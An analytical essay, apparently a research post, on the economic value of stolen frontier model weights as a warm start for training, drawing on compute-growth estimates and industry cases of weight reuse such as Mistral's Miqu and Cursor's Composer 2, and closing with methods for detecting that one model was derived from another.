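Newer growth rates make the gain smaller still. In *Trends in AI*, updated in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the maximum gain is 15/14, or 1.07x.

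The fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, and these aren't always the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with a threefold efficiency gain, this makes r 4.7 and the maximum gain 1.27x. In the same article, Epoch AI expected growth to speed up again with GPT-6.

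Growth could also slow for physical reasons. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year, and that they will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. It also expects the top laboratories' growth to depend more on world chip production once they use a larger share of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate, the maximum gain would be 1.15x, about twice the benefit at fivefold growth but still small.

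### Three thieves

The model's estimate of the saving is very different for thieves with smaller budgets. Let β be 1, and let A be 1 so that every other quantity is a multiple of the stolen model's effective compute.

- The leader starts its next run a year after the theft, with five times the compute and a recipe three times as efficient.
- The peer has the same compute and recipe as the laboratory it stole from.
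- The follower has the same recipe but a fifth of the compute.

| Thief | C | P | From scratch | From the stolen weights | Gain | Compute saved for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5 | 3 | 15 | 16 | 1.07x | 6% |
| Peer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2x | 50% |
| Follower | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6x | 83% |

The follower's compute budget is realistic. In data published in May 2026, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it calls speculative, and that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴. By these estimates, V4-Pro used about 15% as much compute as GPT-5.

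The sixfold gain overstates how much the warm start helps the follower, who already has a model with an effective compute of 1 on the day of the theft and only raises this to 1.2 with further training. The fair comparison is with the better of two alternatives, using the stolen model as it is or training from scratch. Measured that way, the warm start is worth 1.07x to the leader, 2x to the peer and 1.2x to the follower, so the thief who benefits most is one who could have trained the stolen model itself. If β is at most 1, the warm start is worth at most 2x, because A + P × C is at most twice the effective compute of the better alternative.

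These ratios can be converted into time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They found that the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year. Within families of models that shared a recipe, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 0.12 points. A doubling of effective compute is therefore worth about two and a half months of frontier progress:

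- The leader gains about a week.
- The peer gains about two and a half months.
- The follower gains about three weeks beyond the stolen model. Having the stolen model already put it about six months ahead of what it could have trained from scratch.

The conversion is rough because the estimated effect of a doubling comes from three families of Llama models. A doubling corresponds to roughly two to three months, depending on the family.

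P can also be below 1. A thief whose methods are a year behind the laboratory's has a P of about one third, so a run from scratch with the laboratory's budget would reach only 0.33. Starting from the stolen weights, the thief reaches 1.33, a gain of 4x. The thief benefits from the laboratory's newer methods through the weights, but doesn't know those methods and so can't apply them to the next run.

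### When starting over is better

A warm start beats training from scratch only if

β × P × C + A > P × C

Moving the terms with P × C to one side gives (1 − β) × P × C < A, so the condition is

P × C < A / (1 − β)

If β is 0.8, the limit is 5 times A. The leader's P × C is 15, well above the limit. Starting from the stolen weights, the leader reaches 0.8 × 15 + 1 = 13, compared with 15 from scratch. The peer and the follower are below the limit, so they do better with the stolen weights.

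The leader breaks even when β is 14/15, or about 0.93, so its old weights are worth using only if they use nearly all of the current recipe's efficiency. At the highest possible β the leader gains 7%, while at 0.8 it loses 13%, so a leader unsure of β has little reason to take the risk. Barnett reached a similar conclusion and expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most.

Barnett's formula multiplies all of P by β, so a β of 0.8 would also slow the peer, who has no new methods to adopt. The peer's β should be 1 unless β also stands for saturation.

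A thief can also avoid the break-even limit by training a new model from random weights with the stolen one as its teacher, which Barnett calls *kickstarting*. The new model can use every current method, so its effective compute is P × C + α × A, where α is the share of the old model's training that the teacher passes on. In one illustration Barnett sets α at 0.9, which would give the leader an effective compute of 15.9. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where the original paper claimed that a student could reach its teacher's level in as little as a tenth of the usual training steps. That fraction may not hold for language models.

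If kickstarting works this well, the leader should use the stolen model as a teacher rather than a starting point. It might not need to steal the weights either, because paying customers can get a released model's outputs. The weights would still help, because with them the leader could read the full probabilities for every token and generate text without limits or detection.

### Whether old and new compute add up

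The formula assumes that the thief's compute simply adds to the laboratory's. The best support for this comes from continued pretraining at the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model in two halves, and its loss came within 0.02 of a single run's. The formula fits other warm starts badly.

In the upcycling experiment with OLMo-1B, the run from scratch caught up after about 44% of the compute that had gone into the dense model. This should be almost impossible in Barnett's model, because the limit A/(1 − β) is never below A, so a run from scratch can't catch up before its own effective compute equals that of the stolen model. The MoE design is probably more efficient than the dense one, which raises P. But even if it were three times as efficient, β would have to be only 0.24 to match the crossover that Muennighoff and colleagues found.

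More likely, A was much smaller than the compute used to train OLMo-1B. The model was heavily overtrained, so a larger one could have reached the same loss with less compute. An analyst who sets A to the compute the laboratory used will therefore overestimate the value of an overtrained model. A should be the least compute needed to match the model from scratch.

The compute a thief saves can be far less than the compute used to train the stolen model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 150.0 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5. Epoch estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of its speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. A developer as efficient as Moonshot would therefore save only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations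 by starting from GPT-5's weights. Part of Moonshot's efficiency may come from training on the outputs of closed models, as Anthropic has alleged, but a thief could also train on such outputs.

Saturation is another reason to discount A in a long run. Suppose the peer's stolen weights count for only half of A by the end of training, and β is 0.8. The peer then reaches 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, compared with 1 from scratch, so the gain falls from 2x to 1.3x. Both discounts are illustrative assumptions. Halving A makes no sense for the follower, because the result would be 0.66, which is worse than the stolen model. In a short run, the starting point keeps its full value, and saturation only reduces what the new training adds.

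### How fast methods improve

Nobody has measured β for a frontier model. Barnett left it for future research, and the evidence on applying methods to old weights shows which ones transfer well or badly but doesn't give a single value for β. Estimates of P exist, but they differ by more than a factor of ten for the same year.

The widely quoted threefold yearly gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted scaling laws to more than 200 language model evaluations in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their 95% interval is about 1.8- to 5.3-fold, and the estimate covers only pretraining.

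Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale to get a central estimate of sixfold. They measured how much extra compute raised the score within a family of models that shared a recipe, then attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods. The result depends heavily on the family chosen. The first two generations of Llama give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. When the team looked at the models with the most efficient recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

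The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how the least compute needed to reach each of a series of capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. In the LessWrong comments, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift part of the compute from training to use. The MIRI researcher agreed that the exact number was unreliable and expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

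The table shows what each estimate means for a leader with five times the laboratory's compute, one year after the theft:

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Leader's gain if β = 1 | β needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3x | 1.07x | 0.93 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 1.03x | 0.97 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 1.01x | 0.99 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.003x | 0.997 |

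These figures measure different things, so the lower rows understate how useful old weights are. MIRI's estimate measures *catch-up*, the falling cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leaders' outputs and know which goals are achievable. The catch-up rate is the better one for judging how soon a follower could replace stolen weights, but it is a poor guide to a leader's next run.

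P should include only improvements that apply to new training and not to finished weights. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, which improves old weights as well as new ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If a factor of 3 comes from pretraining and the remaining 3.3 from post-training that works on any pretrained model, the leader reaches 3.3 × (15 + 1) from the stolen weights and 3.3 × 15 from scratch. The 3.3 cancels out and the gain stays at 1.07x, whereas putting the whole tenfold improvement into P would give 1.02x.

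The post-training part can be large. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. A thief who knows these methods can apply them to stolen weights that were pretrained before the methods existed.

β also depends on what drives the pretraining gains. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data. If so, β would be high, because old weights can learn from better data. The other suspected cause is a few changes in architecture whose benefit grows with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer and its training were 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵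 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 compute levels, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and data.

A frontier model stolen today already has both improvements, so the thief loses nothing by reusing it. But if a future architecture brings a similar jump, a thief who reused old weights would miss most of the gain, and the advantage of starting over would be greatest for thieves with the most compute. The experiments behind this result used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the effect at frontier scale is an extrapolation. The result is still a reason to use a different P for the leader and the follower.

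Even the agreement among several estimates near threefold may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them measure different things, with two about training efficiency and one about the efficiency of running a model.

### Starting from an open model instead

The peer and the follower can start from an open-weight model instead of stolen or random weights. If B is the effective compute of the best such model, they can reach β × P × C + B without stealing anything.

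According to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May of that year. If the effective compute of frontier models grows 15-fold a year, a four-month lag is a gap of about 2.5-fold, so B is 0.41. The peer then reaches 1.41 from the open model and 2 from the stolen one. The follower reaches 0.61 from the open model and 1.2 from the stolen one.

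Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, which the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain at its pace of 14 points a year.

Tests of hacking ability give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

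The real gap may be wider, since developers can tune a model to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may arise because outside companies host the open models for private tests and may run them at lower quality. Epoch's index also leaves out unreleased closed models, which a thief would most want.

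| Best alternative to the stolen weights | B | Peer's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | none | 2.0x | 6.0x |
| Open model 4 months behind | 0.41 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| Open model 7 months behind | 0.21 | 1.7x | 3.0x |
| Open model 12 months behind | 0.07 | 1.9x | 4.5x |

The follower's gain falls by half or more if a good open model is available within seven months, while the peer's gain changes less. As before, most of the follower's gain comes from having a better model on the day of the theft.

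The table doesn't include the leader, who waits a year before using the weights. If open models stay four months behind the frontier, the best one available by then will be eight months of progress ahead of the stolen model, or about 6 in effective compute. The leader would reach 21 instead of 16 by starting from it. Stolen weights therefore lose their value as a starting point once open models pass them, after about four to seven months at the present lag. The thief would have somewhat longer if the laboratory had not yet released the stolen model.

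These figures all assume that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With slower growth, the same lag in months means a smaller difference in compute, so the gain from theft is smaller. The slower increase in the best models' compute implies growth of 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, an open model four months behind would have a B of 0.6, and the follower would gain only 1.5x.

### From a saved run to a saved budget

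A warm start shortens the final training run, but developers spend most of their research compute on other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of this spending goes to the final runs of released models at three companies. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never release. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took total spending from the companies' IPO filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each model's training run.

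| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

A warm start saves a fraction of the budget equal to the share spent on final runs multiplied by the saving on those runs. With OpenAI's 2024 budget, the leader's 6% saving would be 0.6% of research compute, or about $30 million. A peer with the same budget, planning a run with twice the stolen model's effective compute, would save half of that run, which is about 5% of the budget, or $240 million.

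The follower has no run of this kind to shorten, because its own run from scratch would have reached only 0.2, far below the stolen model. It could cancel that run and save the whole share without a warm start, which for a company like MiniMax would be at most $32 million. Or it could spend the same money on a warm start and finish with a better model than it could have afforded to train from scratch.

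MiniMax's share includes final runs for Hailuo, its family of video models, which stolen language-model weights would do little to replace. Without those runs, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. The figures for all three companies also measure spending, not operations. Processors sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

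In theory, followers should devote a larger share of their spending to final runs than leaders do. A leader spends money to find out which ideas work, while a follower can learn this from publications, rumours, the leader's former employees or the outputs of leading models. MiniMax fits this explanation, since it had the highest share of the three companies and, according to Anthropic, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether the theory holds.

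Followers still have to do experiments because copying is rarely straightforward. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they had the leaders' example. A competitor has to work out which parts of an idea matter, and a new training run then takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. A thief could use the weights to skip part of that run but would need new experiments to find a learning rate, a data mixture and a way to enlarge the model.

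The same figures suggest that a stolen recipe could save more than stolen weights. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 research compute on work other than final runs, nine times as much as it spent on final runs. A thief who learned the results could skip some of that work, though some of it produced nothing useful or concerned later models. If the recipe let the thief avoid even a quarter of that spending, it would save over $1 billion, about twice the cost of all the final runs.

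The final run's share of the budget may have fallen since then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If later models again need much larger final runs, as Epoch expects, the share could rise, along with the part of the budget that a warm start can save.

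## What developers do when they can use another laboratory's weights

Developers can download an open-weight model and continue training it without paying for the compute that produced it, much as a thief could with stolen weights. Their choices are therefore some evidence of what a warm start is worth outside controlled experiments. Some build on another laboratory's weights, while others copy a published design but train from scratch.

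### Mistral, Upstage and ServiceNow

The French company Mistral started one of its first large models from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published in July 2023. The public learned of this only after an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late January 2024. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed Miqu was a quantized copy of Mistral's model, leaked by a customer's employee. He said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few customers. The pretraining ended on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so it took about ten weeks at most.

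The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most tasks in early community tests. Mensch's statement shows that Mistral valued the time it saved by warm-starting, but the statement doesn't give the number of tokens, so this result can't be converted into a saving in compute.

Miqu is also the closest of these cases to theft, because Mistral had not published the weights. VentureBeat reported that someone soon posted a version converted back to a finer number format and that a machine learning researcher expected fine-tuned versions to follow, but neither the conversion nor fine-tuning is a warm start.

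Upstage, a South Korean company, made Mistral 7B deeper. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, a variant of stacking. The researchers took two copies of the model's 32 layers, dropped the last eight from the first copy and the first eight from the second, and joined the rest into a 48-layer model. Layer 24 then leads into layer 9, whereas in plain stacking layer 32 would lead into layer 1. They expected further training to repair the smaller jump more easily.

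After continued pretraining, the model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of that gain came from a grade-school math test, where the score rose from 37.8% to 55.5%. The MMLU score rose by only 1.3 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added layers from that of the added text, but because the gain was so uneven, much of it could have come from the text.

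Mistral hasn't released the training data for its Nemo model, so ServiceNow, an American software company, had to enlarge the model without it, as a thief probably would. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes how the developers duplicated layers in the middle of the model and replayed an existing open data collection, which made up half of the new training mixture. They also tried widening the feed-forward blocks, but training was very unstable at first and they put the idea aside. This agrees with the poor results Du and colleagues got from widening dense models.

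### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The largest of these cases is Composer 2, a coding model that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, released in March 2026. Anysphere started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on mostly code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the results of three tests:

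| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about programming facts (higher is better) | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Error in reconstructing a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Total loss on Cursor's own code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 11.75 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 was better on two of the three, but Cursor preferred Kimi K2.5 for its general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. The developers ignored tests of the models as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically. A thief usually can't choose between models and may get one that is awkward to train on the thief's hardware.

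Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0% for its base model, Kimi K2.5. This test favours Composer 2, because Cursor took the tasks from its engineers' real work and trained the model in the same software environment. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain on the multilingual version of SWE-bench is uncertain, because Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's environment but 73.0% according to Moonshot.

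Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining helps the reinforcement learning that follows. It trained a smaller Qwen model on three amounts of code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after pretraining ended with higher rewards.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) cites a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. If every operation counted equally and nothing was lost at the restart, the warm start saved Cursor about 25% of the compute for a full run. By Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, Cursor's share would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the base model three times. Cursor apparently had enough compute to train its own base model but still preferred to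 use someone else's. The one-quarter figure is unaudited, and the company gave it while defending itself against criticism for not having named the base model.

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor had used the AdamW optimizer for Composer 2, but its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the new model's continued pretraining used Muon, which Moonshot had used to train the original K2. A developer can reuse the same borrowed weights to try a different training method, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights.

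### Developers who started over

In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports ten to twenty times as much compute and adds that the model is meant to work beyond coding. The model is probably Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched in July 2026. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor describing Grok 4.5 as the first model it had built for more than software engineering.

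Barnett's formula suggests that training from scratch was a reasonable choice, even if Kimi K2.5's weights had been very valuable to Cursor a few months earlier. If Kimi K2.5 supplied a quarter of Composer 2's compute, and Composer 2.5 used at least as much compute as Composer 2, then Kimi K2.5 amounts to at most 2.5% of a run ten times as large as Composer 2.5. Starting from it would be worthwhile only if training from the old weights were more than 97.5% as efficient as training from scratch with the current recipe. Composer 2.5 would be a better starting point, but the relative efficiency would still have to exceed 90%, and the new model was also meant to differ in size and purpose.

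Moonshot's Kimi K2 is harder to explain. Its architecture is close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which Moonshot could have downloaded about half a year before K2 came out. *Kimi K2* (2025) compares the two:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active weights | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 8 |
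| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 3 | 1 |

Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The length and description of that run imply that it started from random weights. Starting from DeepSeek-V3 would have meant adding 128 experts to nearly every layer, removing half of the attention heads, converting two dense layers to mixture-of-experts layers, and switching from AdamW to Muon. The experiments on older weights suggest that each of these changes is possible, but nobody seems to have published a run that combines them at this scale.

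The cost rule gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for K2 and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot was therefore close to the *peer* in Barnett's model, the kind of developer that should gain most from a warm start. But Moonshot had better methods than DeepSeek-V3 used. Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW, and by Moonshot's own scaling law, selecting 8 of 384 experts instead of 8 of 256 reduces the compute needed by another factor of 1.15. These figures put K2's effective compute at about 2.1 times DeepSeek-V3's. A warm start would have been better than training from scratch if it kept more than about 53% of the new recipe's efficiency. If saturation halved the value of the old weights, the threshold would be about 76%.

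Moonshot used DeepSeek's architecture but trained its own base model, either because it expected the old weights to do worse or for other reasons. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained in a blog post that the company had tested many alternatives to DeepSeek's design at small scale and none did better. Moonshot was already introducing a new optimizer and a larger model, and didn't want to add a third untested change. Liu doesn't discuss reusing DeepSeek's weights, but the same caution would count against it, since a failed conversion could waste a run costing millions of dollars. Training its own base also left Moonshot better placed to continue training it later, as it did with K2.5.

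SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained from scratch with even less compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half of what Kimi K2 took. The company didn't start from an open model or its own earlier model, A.X K1. It credits better data for gains of over 30 points on some benchmarks, despite using fewer tokens than before. But training old weights on plentiful new data also works, so better data alone doesn't explain why the company started over.

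Some developers are also moving away from using other laboratories' weights for parts of a model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, developers usually start the part that processes images from someone else's trained weights, but Moonshot trained K3's from scratch.

### Whether starting over means the weights were worth little

It would be easy to conclude from Kimi K2 and A.X K2 that a warm start isn't worth much. But developers also start over for reasons that have little to do with compute, and some of those reasons wouldn't affect a thief:

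| Reason to train from scratch | Would it affect a thief? |
|---|---|
| Licence terms | no |
| Reputation | only if others see the new model |
| A different size or design | yes |
| So much compute that old weights add little | only a thief with a very large budget |
| Risk of a conversion nobody has tested | yes |
| The developer's own models are better than any open one | no, if the stolen model is better still |

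Licences probably explain little here. DeepSeek allows others to build commercial products on V3, and Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 shows that a company can reach an agreement with a model's developer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Cursor had built on its model, and that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

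Reputation seems to matter more. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes a backlash after users found that Composer 2 came from a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it "a miss". A company that wants investors or governments to see it as an independent developer may pay for a full run to avoid such a backlash. A thief who sells a model has a stronger reason to worry, because discovery would expose the theft, but a thief who uses it only internally does not have this concern.

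The leading laboratories' practice is weak evidence about the value of stolen weights, for the reason given in the last row of the table. OpenAI or Anthropic would gain nothing by starting from an open model worse than one it already has, but it might still find a rival's unreleased model useful.

Counting developers who say they started from scratch would also underestimate how common reuse is. The public learned the origins of Miqu because someone leaked it, and of Composer 2 because users noticed references to Kimi. Other developers may have started from open weights without anyone finding out.

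Cases where a developer reused weights are therefore stronger evidence than cases where it did not. Mistral wanted a model quickly, Upstage had limited hardware, and Cursor wanted to spend its compute on coding. All three judged a warm start better than their alternatives at the time. Cursor's later decision, made with ten times the compute, is consistent with the prediction that a warm start helps less as the new run gets larger. Ai2's decision to train its mixtures of experts from scratch also depended partly on the length of the planned run. Kimi K2 remains the best reason to doubt that a peer would get the full twofold gain, because neither its budget nor DeepSeek's licence explains the choice not to start from DeepSeek's weights.

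### Detecting descent from the weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can test whether those weights were derived from another model's. A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how much such a test can establish.

In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues accused Huawei in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* of upcycling its model from Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They give their affiliation only as the Honest AGI Community. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab publicly denied the accusation and said it had developed and trained the model itself.

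The test works in three steps:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four main attention tables. A model with 48 layers gives four lists of 48 numbers.
2. Rescale each list to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that only its shape across the layers matters.
3. Calculate the correlation between the corresponding lists of the two models.

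For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found similar patterns in the feed-forward blocks. As a check, they applied the method to Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a dense model, and again found strong similarity in the attention tables.

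This evidence is suggestive but has a serious weakness. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, nearly as high as 0.927, so similar training methods alone might produce a high value. Wang and colleagues also found that weight size rises smoothly across the layers of well-trained models, which would raise the correlation between unrelated ones. The test also has no reliable false-alarm rate, because neighbouring layers are alike and the 48 layers therefore don't provide 48 independent measurements.

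*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a better-founded method, which tests the hypothesis that two models began from separate random weights. The units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and reordering the connected weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and random initialization makes every order equally likely. Two independently trained models should therefore match no better in their actual order than after one model's units are shuffled. A model derived from another tends to keep its units in the inherited order, so shuffling destroys the match.

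An analyst can make 99 shuffled copies of one model and compare the original and each copy with the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of matching better than all 99 copies. Using more copies allows a smaller probability. The test is valid whatever data the two models trained on, which answers the objection that similar training makes unrelated models look alike. Of the 210 possible pairs among 21 open-weight models, the method correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had gone through a lot of fine-tuning.

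These exact probabilities require assumptions about the models' architecture and training. For models with changed architectures, the paper uses a second test whose result is not an exact probability but behaved like one in experiments. This test can also identify which parts of two models are related, which would be useful in a case like Pangu, where the accusation concerns a dense model turned into a mixture of experts. Neither test shows which model came first, so an investigator still needs release dates or other records.

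*AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns instead of comparing their weights directly. It gives each model pairs of prompts that differ by one word, chosen to create a contradiction, and records how the attention in each layer shifts. The shifts were similar among descendants of Llama 2 7B but clearly different in Qwen2.5-7B.

It is less certain how well any of this evidence lasts through a long warm start. Yoon and colleagues argue that their fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of further training, a figure they cite from Huawei's report. But that assumes Pangu descends from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. Their undisputed examples are mostly fine-tuned models, which change far less.

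The upcycling experiments of He and colleagues give some independent support. Even at a high learning rate, the experts in their small model stayed clearly similar to the original feed-forward block, whereas unrelated tables of that size would show almost no similarity. But their run was much shorter than a frontier model's original training. Kimi K2 and K2.5 would allow a better test because both are open, their relationship is known, and K2.5 was reportedly trained on about 15 trillion more tokens.

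All of these methods need access to both models' internals. A laboratory that suspects a theft can compare its weights with those of a model the thief has published, but not with those of a model the thief keeps on its own servers.
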